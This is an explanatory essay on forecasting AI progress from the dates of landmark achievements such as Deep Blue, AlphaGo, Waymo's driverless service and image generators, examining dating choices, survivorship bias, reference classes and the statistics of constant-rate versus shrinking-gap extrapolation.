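# Extrapolating AI milestones from chess, Go, driving and generative art, and how far such forecasts can be trusted

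## What it means to extrapolate from AI milestones

Milestone extrapolation is a way of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) from the dates of its landmark events. The forecaster lists striking firsts by computer systems, measures the gaps between them, and infers when the next one will come. A related method uses yearly measurements of a score, such as a chess rating, instead of events. People often conflate the two, although they need different data and rest on different assumptions.

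Four landmarks recur on such lists, and the oldest comes from chess. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match in New York. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, no computer had previously won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls.

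Go is a board game in which two players place stones to enclose territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol in four of five games in Seoul. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), called Lee the top player of the past decade.

The driving milestone is the opening of Waymo's ride-hailing service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, on 8 October 2020. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo (2020) described the service as fully driverless, and according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), no human controlled the cars from inside or remotely.

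Generative art, in which a program makes a picture from a typed description, has no match result or single launch date to mark its milestone. DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached a wide public during 2022, so that year is a reasonable choice. All four milestone dates are debatable because each depends on what counts as the achievement.

### From a list of events to a date

Extrapolating from AI milestones takes six steps, of which only the middle ones are arithmetic: choose the events, date them, measure the gaps between them, fit a rule, project it forward, and interpret the result as the date when AI will gain some further ability.

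A milestone is a stated achievement that an AI system either has or has not reached, but whether anyone can tell depends on the wording. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in an early talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recorded the prediction in a 2016 study of past AI forecasts. Anyone can check the chess prediction against the list of champions, but the music prediction doesn't specify which critics must agree, how many of them, or how much value is enough.

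Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed forecasts of advanced AI for Open Philanthropy in the same year, showed how much work it takes to make a vague milestone precise. He turned the idea of a machine that can do most human jobs into a numerical test. For 95% of the occupations that US labour statisticians list, the machine must match the median paid worker after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. Changing the thresholds to 70% of occupations, twelve months and equal cost produces a different milestone, which is more useful to someone studying the job market and could easily be reached years before or after the first.

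Once the events have dates, the forecaster measures the gaps between successive milestones. Deep Blue's match and AlphaGo's were 18 years and 10 months apart. The Phoenix service came about 4 years and 7 months after AlphaGo's match, and the picture generators roughly two years after that. The forecaster then chooses a rule for projecting the next gap. One rule that fits is that each gap lasts less than half as long as the one before it, which would have put the next milestone around 2023. A forecaster who uses the average gap, a little over eight years, gets a date around 2030 from the same four events.

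Extrapolating from the spacing of past milestones gives a date for the next milestone, whatever it turns out to be. A forecaster who treats this as the date for a particular ability, such as running a laboratory unaided, has to assume that this ability comes next. That assumption is easy to overlook, and the spacing of chess, Go, driverless taxis and AI-generated pictures provides no information about whether it is true.

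Much reasoning of this kind never gets as far as an explicit rule. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), the wait since AlphaGo is a reason for doubt: the match against Lee was by then more than two years old, and nothing comparable seemed to have followed. Crowded milestones can prompt the opposite reading. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes a chart in *Time* magazine on which AI reaches or passes human skill at one task after another, and treats it as a sign of accelerating progress that anyone with a longer forecast has to explain. (The essay's own estimate for human-level AI still runs to decades.)

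### Following a score

The other method uses repeated measurements of the same thing. The forecaster fits a line or curve to them and looks for the date at which it crosses a threshold, the level that stands for reaching the milestone. This is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a rule to past data and assuming that it continues to hold. Projecting from the gaps between events is also trend extrapolation in a loose sense, but four events give only three gaps, whereas a score recorded every year for twenty years gives twenty points, all in the same unit.

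Chess has the best-known scale of this sort, the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. In *Chess ability of the best computers*, Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) compiled Elo ratings for the strongest programs, using data from the Swedish computer-chess association SSDF and Chess.com.

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that a chess organisation calculates from game results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score in one game is

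E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Take a player with a rating of 2,000 against one with 1,800. D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. The conversion table in the regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, has the same 0.76 for any difference from 198 to 206 points. A pair at 2,800 and 2,600 has the same expected score as a pair at 2,000 and 1,800.

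A rating is a running estimate that each new game corrects a little. To update it, FIDE subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score and multiplies the difference by a factor that is 20 for most adults below 2,400. If the weaker player in the example wins, that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

The formula is a fairly good approximation. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2,000. The formula ignores who moves first, and players with the white pieces scored about 0.04 points a game more than it predicts, equivalent to about 35 rating points. Players facing much stronger opponents also did slightly better than predicted, but among chess programs rated above 2,900, the stronger program did better than predicted. A hundred-point gap between two programs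 may therefore not reflect quite the same difference in strength as a hundred-point gap between two people, and anyone who projects a program's rating up to a human champion's has to assume that the discrepancy is small enough to ignore.

The rating scale itself can also change. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, describes how FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to correct years of downward drift. Under the conversion rule he gives, a player rated 1,500 moved to 1,700 without playing a game. Someone who plotted that player's ratings without knowing about the correction would see a sudden 200-point improvement.

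### One invented case, worked both ways

Suppose there are four board games, A, B, C and D. Machines beat the human champion at A in 2000, at B in 2008 and at C in 2014. At the end of 2014, somebody wants to predict when a machine will beat the champion at D.

The forecaster has two gaps to work from, 8 years and 6 years. Their average is 7 years, which gives 2021. If the gap keeps shrinking by two years each time, the next one is 4 years, which gives 2018. Neither calculation uses any fact about game D, so each would give the same date whether game D were poker or table tennis.

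A forecaster working from a score ignores A, B and C and looks up how well programs play D. Suppose the programs' ratings from 2010 to 2014 were 2,000, 2,055, 2,090, 2,150 and 2,200, on the same scale as the human players, and the human champion is rated 2,500. The best straight line through the five ratings rises 49.5 points a year and reaches 2,500 in 2020.

The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 deserve very different amounts of trust, despite being so close. Prediction intervals show the difference. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next observation with a stated probability, here 90%. The standard formulas assume that the observations scatter randomly around the rule in a bell curve. On that assumption, the rating for 2015 should land between about 2,226 and 2,269, and the line should cross the champion's level between 2019 and 2021. The same calculation for the next gap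 gives a range from minus 4 to plus 18 years. A negative gap is impossible, but the formula produces one because two gaps provide almost no information about how widely gaps vary. In practice, the forecast is "at any time until 2032".

Both intervals assume that the rule keeps holding. If the people who write programs for D run out of ideas in 2016, progress will depart from the line, and the narrow interval around it will be wrong.

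The forecaster who works from gaps also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that D resembles A, B and C. Those three games are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The base rate is how often an event occurs in the reference class, per case or per year. Machines beat a champion three times between the start of 2000 and the end of 2014, a base rate of one every five years. If the count starts in 1990 instead, the same three events give a base rate of about one every eight years.

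Real cases can differ far more than these invented ones. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on AI forecasting, has estimated how long programs took to progress through the range of human skill at single tasks, which is different from the time between milestones. Programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess, and over 30 years at Go. At the strategy video game StarCraft, they took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in 3 years. A forecaster's base rate for a new ability therefore depends on whether they think it is more like chess or more like sorting photographs.

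### What a threshold has to mean

Unlike most scales, chess ratings already mark the threshold a program must reach, because the human champion has a rating too. In a May 2013 essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote that progress on a measure must be predictable enough to extrapolate, and that a given level on it must robustly imply that the ability has arrived. MIRI knew of no measure at the time that met both conditions for human-level AI.

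Many measures of AI progress are predictable but don't show what a model will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, uses the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Extending a steady trend like this by another year or two often works reasonably well. But nobody can calculate how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess without building it and having it play.

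Muehlhauser found the same problem in the most common projection of his day, which extended the trend in the price of computing power to the date when a machine as powerful as the human brain would become affordable. The price trend was long and regular, but estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and the forecasts he collected put that date anywhere from about 2019 to 2087. Machines of that power might also still lack the right software. He gave the approach very little weight, and better price data probably would not have changed his mind, because the uncertainty was about how much computing power was needed.

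### Why people use milestones at all

People extrapolate from milestones partly because they are public, even though a handful of events seems like weak evidence next to a long series of measurements. The world's press covered the games against Kasparov and Lee, and readers who have never heard of perplexity can understand that the champion lost. Experts can also make predictions about milestones that later readers can check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists made predictions about 32 milestones, including folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds.

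The better reason to extrapolate from milestones is that there is often nothing else to extrapolate from. No common scale exists for chess ratings, the quality of pictures and the safety of taxi rides. MIRI pointed out in its essay that it is unclear how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters, and it found no trend in software, except possibly in computer chess, as robust over decades as the growth of computing power. For a question about AI in general, a list of milestones may be the only record that covers all the abilities.

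IBM, DeepMind and Waymo each published the account of their own success, so the record of AI milestones comes partly from companies with an interest in how it reads. Both Hassabis and Waymo used the word "milestone" for their success. Companies also choose which contests to stage and which launches to announce, so the best-known events are probably not a fair sample of what AI systems had learned to do.

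Whether dates extrapolated from such material can be trusted is an empirical matter that involves several questions. If two people separately listed the milestones of AI, would they pick the same events and dates? Do the gaps between milestones follow any rule more closely than chance would produce? Where a score existed, did it rise steadily, and did it cross the threshold when the event people cared about happened? What happened to the trend when researchers changed their methods or companies multiplied their budgets? How accurate have similar projections been for other technologies, where more of the predicted dates have passed? And were experts' dates for AI milestones any more accurate than those found by extending a straight line through the data?

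## Choosing the milestones and dating them

A milestone's date depends on the criterion. Chess can be dated to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, or to 2006, when the best program's rating first passed the best human's. The argument for the later date is that a champion can lose a short match to a weaker opponent. Both dates are valid, and the other three milestones leave just as much room for disagreement.

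| Milestone | Date | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | May 1997 | A program beats the reigning champion in a match |
| | 2006 | The top program's rating passes the highest human rating |
| Go | March 2016 | A program beats one of the world's best players in a match |
| | May 2017 | A program beats the top-ranked player in a match |
| Driving | October 2005 | A car with nobody aboard finishes a 132-mile desert course |
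| | October 2020 | The public can hail a car without a driver in part of one city |
| | Not yet reached | A car can drive itself anywhere that a person could |
| Generative art | November 2015 | A neural network draws small, blurry pictures from captions |
| | August 2022 | Anyone can download a program that makes detailed pictures on request |
| | No agreed date | People cannot tell the pictures from human work |

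The last entry has no date because the answer depends on which pictures people see, who judges them and how many mistakes count as failure.

The dates used so far for the four milestones give gaps that shrink steadily, from almost 19 years to about two. If we instead use the earliest date in the table for each milestone, driving and art both come before Go, and the gaps are 8.4, 10.1 and 0.3 years, with no obvious pattern.

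The average gap is less sensitive than the individual gaps, but only in one respect. For a list of n events,

average gap = (last date − first date) / (n − 1)

and the dates in between cancel out. It makes no difference to the average whether Go fell in 2016 or 2017. Moving chess from 1997 to 2006, however, moves the start of the list, and the average drops from 8.4 years to a little over five. A forecaster who thinks that the gaps are shrinking by some regular amount can't ignore any of the dates.

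### How long machines took to cross the human range

Measuring a period is one way to avoid relying on a single famous day. For several tasks, AI Impacts looked for the date when programs were about as good as a human beginner and the date when they matched or passed the best people. The number of years between the two dates is the task's crossing time.

For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the human range from an Elo rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, to 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's record. Programs took about 49 years to cross that range. In 1957, what seems to have been the first program able to play a complete game played at a rating of around 800. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish list of computer ratings, while the human record at that time was Kasparov's 2,851.

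AI Impacts did not use 1997 because Deep Blue's match win that year doesn't imply that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. Six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. If a program is exactly as strong as the champion and half their games are draws, it will win a six-game match outright about 39% of the time. A program rated 50 points below the champion will still win about one match in five. Kasparov outscored Deep Blue 6.5 to 5.5 over the twelve games of their 1996 and 1997 matches, although IBM improved the machine between the two.

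For Go, the date when AI passed the best humans is better established than the date when it passed beginners. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) chose May 2017 as the end date, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace accepted that this match did not prove AlphaGo the stronger player overall, and used a later result to support the date. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the new one should win more than half, assuming that differences in strength add up, as they do on the Elo scale. For the start date, Grace had only informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level earlier, so the estimated crossing time of 30 years is a minimum.

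The early data are poor throughout, as AI Impacts warned. The rating of 800 for 1957 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not appear to give a source for it. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, cautioned that programs in the early years tended not to enter human tournaments and so had no ratings.

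The dates for draughts, or checkers, are even less reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a crossing time of about 38 years, from a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM showed on television in 1956 to a championship match in 1994. The data come mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts calls them "somewhat unreliable". Part of its evidence that Samuel's program had reached beginner level in 1956 is a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it play.

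Both the start and end dates are uncertain for StarCraft. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that AI took about 21 years to cross that range. He started the count in 1998, when the game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs told him privately that beating a beginner had probably been possible from the start. He ended it in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional, MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

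Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet, a photograph-sorting test, in only 3 years. The rules allow five guesses per picture. For the beginner level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people, a mix of AI Impacts staff and friends, who got between 74% and 89% of pictures right. The trained level is the score of one person, the better of two annotators who had studied many of the categories. That person got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong. A program beat that in 2015, with an error rate of 4.5%.

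The difference between chess and ImageNet holds despite these weaknesses. Even if the starting date for chess is ten years too early, programs still took almost four decades to cross the human range. But the human range means something different in each case. Thousands of people devote their lives to chess, so the top of its range is very high. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and a person who did so for years might have set a score that took programs much longer to beat. Programs probably crossed the ImageNet range in only 3 years partly because people had practised the task so little.

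For many other abilities, nobody can measure a crossing time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, set out to answer AI Impacts' question for more tasks but, largely for practical reasons, turned mostly to comparing the strengths and weaknesses of people and programs. For example, researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no data for the lower end of the range. The upper end can also be vague. *"Superhuman" isn't well specified* accepts that the word is sometimes clear, as in chess, but argues that many abilities people care about are more like persuasion, where performance is hard to measure.

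### Lists of successes

Like lists of milestones, crossing times are biased because they leave out whatever machines have not yet managed. AI Impacts can calculate a complete crossing time only once a program has reached the top of the human range, so a task at which programs have remained below the best people for sixty years is left out of the average.

Suppose that researchers set five goals in the same year. They reach three of them after 10, 20 and 30 years, and the other two are still out of reach after 40. The average for the three successes is 20 years, but the average for all five must be more than 28, because the remaining two will each take more than 40. If researchers never reach one of them, there is no average to calculate.

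Published lists often include only successes by design. AI Index (2018), an annual survey of the field, added four achievements that year to its timeline of "instances where AI shows human and superhuman abilities". The entries may all be accurate, but they don't show how many abilities researchers were pursuing without success. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would compose music that critics accepted as beautiful. A list like this would have had no entry for that when the ten years ran out, and it would have none for a car that can drive anywhere.

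The number of successes on the list matters as much as the missing failures. Six more famous events are easy to find:

| Event | Date | Years since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook takes the man-machine checkers title | August 1994 | – |
| Deep Blue beats the chess champion | May 1997 | 2.7 |
| IBM's Watson beats two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | February 2011 | 13.8 |
| A program makes fewer ImageNet errors than a trained person | December 2015 | 4.8 |
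| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 0.3 |
| Libratus beats four leading poker professionals | January 2017 | 0.9 |
| AlphaStar beats a StarCraft professional | December 2018 | 1.9 |
| Waymo opens its driverless service to the public | October 2020 | 1.8 |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory methods | November 2020 | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, a picture generator, goes on public release | August 2022 | 1.7 |

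These ten events span 28 years, so the nine gaps between them average 3.1 years. The gaps between the four landmarks alone average 8.4 years. The first average is shorter only because the forecaster has divided about the same period into more pieces. Any event added between the first and the last will shorten it further. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* lists wins over the Othello world champion in 1997 and over Scrabble champions in 1998, and adding those two reduces the average to 2.5 years.

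The three-year average also describes the ten gaps poorly, because six are shorter than two years and one is almost fourteen.

Several of the dates are open to dispute. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, dates its victory to 18 August 1994 in *World Checkers Champion* (2019) and describes it as the first win by a program in a human world championship at any game. But according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*, the title passed to Chinook because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew after six games, all of them draws. The checkers federations had only recently created that title, for the best person against the best machine, because they had not wanted a computer to play for the human championship.

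April 1994 is an alternative for anyone who requires a win in actual play. That month, Chinook beat the official human champion, Derek Oldbury, in a test match whose score both sides kept secret. A date that leaves no room for doubt is 2007, when Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play and found a strategy that never loses from the opening position.

Even the order of events can vary between lists. Business Insider's timeline puts AlphaGo's victories in Europe and Korea in 2015, but the Seoul match took place in March 2016. Henshall's (2023) *Time* article, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, begins with the 2016 Go match and then says that AI can now recognise images better than people, which AI Impacts dates to 2015 for ImageNet. A forecaster could equally use 2012 as the ImageNet date. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends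 in image recognition* reports that AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of images in that year's contest, while every other team mislabelled at least a quarter.

Seven of the ten events fall between December 2015 and August 2022. Progress may well have sped up, but people also remember recent events more easily and are more likely to think them important. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber found that the interval between computing breakthroughs had roughly halved each time: the mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable machine in the 1830s, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s, and the World Wide Web in 1990. He then asked whether the acceleration in his own list only reflects how people allocate memory to the past.

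Schmidhuber's pattern also depends on his leaving out the changes from relays to tubes and from tubes to transistors, which he classed as predictable, incremental progress. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) groups the transistor with nuclear energy and DNA as one of the 14 great turning points since humans tamed fire. If Schmidhuber had also counted the transistor as a milestone, his last gap of about fifty years would have split in two and the halving would have disappeared.

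Modis tried harder than most to keep his own preferences out of his list of milestones. He pooled 128 events from several lists and merged those that clustered in time. One list came from the astronomer Carl Sagan and another from a Nobel laureate in chemistry, but a third was partly his own and a fourth was ChatGPT output that he edited. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but only four scientists, two of them laureates, are listed as contributing extra events, and they did so after seeing the existing list. Pooling reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but it can't do much about a taste that all the contributors share, such as a preference for the recent past, and people who have read the same histories will tend to name the same events.

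### The AI effect

Success can also change what people regard as an achievement. According to *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning (2024)*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used the term "AI effect" for the way people redefine artificial intelligence to exclude whatever a machine has just done, on the grounds that it never needed intelligence. Chess is the standard example. *Measuring Intelligence through Games (2011)* says that after Deep Blue's victory, nearly all commentators agreed that chess could not require intelligence, since a simple search and a massive database had been enough to win.

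Anyone compiling a list of milestones afterwards has to decide whether to use the old criterion or the new one. If they drop checkers and chess as "mere search", the list starts later and has fewer events. The change of criterion is a bigger problem for forecasts, because someone can correctly predict that a machine will do a certain thing by a certain year and still be wrong about its significance if, by then, nobody thinks it shows what it was supposed to show.

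Experiments give some support to the psychology behind this. Stanford's business school describes one in which Monin and Santoro had about 800 people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about trees, and then rate how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people think of as distinctively human. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment concerned ideas of human nature rather than lists of AI achievements, but it shows that after one article about AI, people defined being human more by what they think separates them from machines.

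The date of an art milestone depends especially heavily on how the test is run, because people's opinions are the only measure. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. A milestone such as "people judge the pictures as good as a human artist's" could therefore arrive years earlier in a blind test than in a gallery with accurate labels.

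Some of the shifting is reasonable, though. Before 1997 people could sincerely believe that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that it would not, and people who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned something. *AI Evaluation (2014)* says, roughly, that this often happens to a task once somebody solves it without full-fledged intelligence. The fault is in changing the criterion without saying so, because readers then can't tell whether the forecast was wrong about the date or about what the event would prove.

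Criteria can also become less strict. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities? (2017)* gives the example of machine translation. Early researchers measured a system by how far it fell short of perfect accuracy, since a wrong translation might cause a political crisis. Today, someone who can't read French is happy with any translation of a French page that conveys the gist. Machine translation met this new criterion years ago but met the old one later, if at all, and its commercial success makes it easy to forget that the criterion changed.

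### Whether unlike achievements belong together

Even when every date is settled, the average gap between past milestones helps predict the next one only if those milestones form a sensible reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions (2026)* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in 1949 that the same event fits into many reference classes, which yield different probabilities. The paper argues that this isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities and no event has a single true one. Even if this is right philosophically, a forecaster who publishes a date still has to justify choosing one class over another.

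Forecasters of large projects have an established procedure for this, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management (2013)* describes. They find a class of similar past projects, work out how the results were distributed, and place the new project within that distribution. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky underlies the method, liked to illustrate it with a school curriculum he helped write. His team expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked a member who knew of comparable teams how they had fared, the member recalled that around 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

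That reference class was useful because its members were doing nearly the same job and it included the teams that failed. The ten AI milestones have neither advantage. The list mixes championship matches with a test score, a scientific assessment, a taxi service and a software release. Some depended on whether a company would pay for a match, others on whether a product was safe enough to sell. Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. If he was right, the time between two board-game victories is a bad guide to how long a physical skill will take.

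Narrowing the class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. Of the ten events, only checkers, chess and Go are board games in which both players can see everything. They give two gaps, of 2.7 and 18.8 years, with an average of nearly eleven. Adding Othello brings the average down to about seven. A class of machines that move about among the public contains only the driverless taxi, and one event has no gap to measure. No amount of care over the dates gets round this, and anyone who prefers the wide class has to argue that games, photographs, proteins and traffic have something in common that sets the pace for them all. (Faster computers are the obvious candidate, but in that case it would make more sense to measure the computers.)

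Much of this trouble arguably comes from drawing up lists after the event. Forecasters can instead fix the list in advance and write down a criterion for each entry, as the survey with 32 milestones did. Successes then can't be chosen for their fame, and criteria can't drift unnoticed. The goals that machines fail to reach also stay on the list, so if a third of the entries come true within five years, everyone can see that two-thirds did not.

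Even when the list is fixed, its entries differ in size, and whoever writes it decides how many small and large achievements to include. Researchers are also likely to think of goals their colleagues are already working on, which may be nearer than goals nobody has thought to attempt. Written criteria can also be ambiguous. If someone in 1990 had listed "a program beats the world checkers champion in a match", the judges in August 1994 would have had to choose which of two matches to judge by. One was a title match with six draws and a human player who was ill. The other was a test match in which the program Chinook had beaten the official champion by a score that was still secret.

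## Projecting the next milestone from the gaps between past ones

Suppose a forecaster accepts these dates for the four milestones: Deep Blue's win in May 1997, AlphaGo's in March 2016, Waymo's public opening in October 2020, and the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The gaps are about 18.8, 4.6 and 1.9 years, an average of 8.4. If the forecaster treats the differences between the gaps as chance variation around a fixed average, the fifth milestone should arrive in early 2031. If the forecaster instead assumes that the gaps will keep shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many more milestones should have arrived by about the middle of 2023.

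### Assuming a constant rate

Adding the mean gap of 8.4 years to August 2022 gives early 2031. To put a range around that date, the forecaster has to assume something about how gaps vary. The bell-curve formula used earlier for the invented board games fails again, because it gives a 90% range of minus 22 to plus 39 years for the next gap, and a gap can't be negative.

The exponential distribution avoids negative waits. It describes the time between events that happen independently at a constant average rate, so the chance of an event in the next month is the same however long ago the last one was. Short waits are common, and very long ones are rare but possible.

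Three gaps give only a rough estimate of the true mean, even if the assumption holds. If T is the total of the gaps, n is their number and μ is the true mean gap, then 2T/μ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which is six here. This quantity falls between 1.64 and 12.59 nine times out of ten. Dividing 2T, which is 50.6 years, by each of those numbers gives a 90% confidence interval for the mean gap of about 4 to 31 years.

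The next gap is harder to predict than the mean, because it will vary around a mean that nobody knows. The chance that it lasts longer than x years is

P(gap > x) = (1 + x/T)^(−n)

With T = 25.3 and n = 3, this equals 0.95 at 0.4 years, 0.5 at 6.6 years and 0.05 at 43 years. The 90% prediction interval runs from early 2023 to about 2066. The median is early 2029, meaning there is an even chance that the milestone comes by then. This is about two years earlier than the date from the mean gap, because a few very long waits raise an average.

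A hindcast tests the rule by applying it only to data available at an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what followed. In October 2020 there were two gaps, averaging 11.7 years, so the rule would have put the next milestone in 2032. It came in 2022. The 90% interval would have contained that date, but it ran from about 0.6 to 81 years, which is so wide that it's hard to give the forecast much credit.

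### Assuming that the gaps shrink

The simplest shrinking rule multiplies each gap by the same ratio, r, to get the next. The second gap is 0.24 times the first and the third is 0.41 times the second. The usual way to fit a single ratio is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms of the gaps, and with three gaps this gives

r = √(third gap / first gap) = √(1.9/18.8) ≈ 0.32

The middle gap drops out, so the October 2020 date for driving matters only through the length of the last gap.

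The next gap is then about seven months. The ones after it last about ten weeks, three weeks and one week. By the sixteenth new milestone, the wait since the fifteenth is less than a second. Because r + r² + r³ + … adds up to r/(1 − r) whenever r is below 1, all these waits together have a finite total, and the milestones pile up at

limit = last date + last gap × r/(1 − r)

which here is August 2022 plus 1.9 × 0.32/0.68, or about 0.9 years. That is the middle of 2023. No list of real events can be infinite, so the rule had to fail at some point, and it left itself less than a year.

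The limit is also very sensitive to the dates. Dating chess to 2006 and Go to May 2017, and dropping driving because no car can yet drive everywhere, leaves two gaps. In whole years they are 11 and 5, a ratio of 0.45, which puts the limit in 2026. Counting in months puts it in 2027. Keeping driving on the list, with the new dates for chess and Go, puts it at the end of 2023. Using the earliest defensible date for each landmark gives a list that ends with the Seoul match and has a limit in April 2016.

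The rule also did badly in the hindcast. In October 2020 the two known gaps had a ratio of 0.24, so the rule implied infinitely many more milestones by the spring of 2022. The next milestone, Stable Diffusion, did not come out until August 2022.

None of this is obvious from how well the rule fits. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The constant-ratio rule has an R² of 0.98 on the logarithms of the three gaps. But a straight line fitted to any three points evenly spaced along the horizontal axis has an R² of at least 0.75 if each point is lower than the last, so the shrinking gaps almost guaranteed a high R².

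### Are the gaps really shrinking?

A forecaster might drop the exact ratio and still say that milestones are speeding up. The natural check is to calculate how often a process with a constant rate would produce the same apparent speedup by chance.

Under a constant rate, the six possible orders of three gaps are equally likely, so the gaps would shrink steadily one time in six, which is unremarkable. Their sizes are a little more striking, because the first gap takes up 74.5% of the span from the first event to the last. A first gap at least that long requires both middle events to fall in the last 25.5% of the span. Under a constant rate, each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the span, so this would happen about 7% of the time (0.255² ≈ 0.065).

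That figure is meaningful only if the forecaster chose the test before seeing the dates. In practice, people see that the first gap is long and then ask how unlikely that is. They would also have found a pattern if the long gap had come last (a slowdown in AI) or in the middle (a winter between two booms). The chance that any one of the three gaps takes up at least 74.5% of the span is about 19%, three times the chance for the first gap alone. Steadily growing gaps would have looked like a pattern too, and the chance that the gaps either steadily shrink or steadily grow is one in three, compared with one in six for shrinking alone.

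The choice of dates also affects whether the gaps appear to shrink. Each of the four landmarks has at least two defensible dates: 1997 or 2006 for chess, 2016 or 2017 for Go, 2005 or 2020 for driving, and 2015 or 2022 for art. Of the sixteen possible combinations of these dates, the gaps shrink steadily only in the four that use the later date for both driving and art. I expect most people who draw a chart showing acceleration picked those dates for good reasons, but the acceleration still depends on them.

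A longer list of ten famous events, from checkers in August 1994 to Stable Diffusion in August 2022, allows a better test. If the rate were constant, the eight events in between should scatter evenly over the 28 years, with an average date near the midpoint, 14 years in. Their average is 20.2 years in. At a constant rate, an average that late would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, which looks like decent evidence that the pace picked up.

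Now add the two wins mentioned earlier, over the Othello champion in 1997 and over Scrabble champions in 1998. The chance rises to about 14%. Two board-game results from the 1990s, which most people have forgotten, are enough to remove most of the evidence. The statistics can't settle whether those two belong on the list, and progress may well have accelerated. A list that someone compiled in 2022 from memorable events is just a poor instrument for finding out. (With a list fixed in advance and four new gaps, steady shrinking would happen by luck only one time in 24.)

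### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has published the simplest version of the shrinking-gap rule, in which each gap is half the previous one (r = 0.5). The computing breakthroughs on his list, described earlier, are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years apart, ending with the World Wide Web in 1990. He inferred that the next radical change would come by 2015 and that the series would converge between 2030 and 2040. At this ratio the remaining gaps add up to the last one, so the formula puts the limit at 1990 plus 50, or 2040, the later end of his range.

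However, he gives ranges for two of his four dates, 1834–1840 for Babbage's programmable machine and 1931–1941 for the theory of computation and the first working computers. If we fit the ratio instead of assuming one half, the limit falls in 2056 using the start of each range and in 2034 using the end. Ranges are reasonable because inventions take years, but here ranges of six and ten years lead to forecasts 22 years apart.

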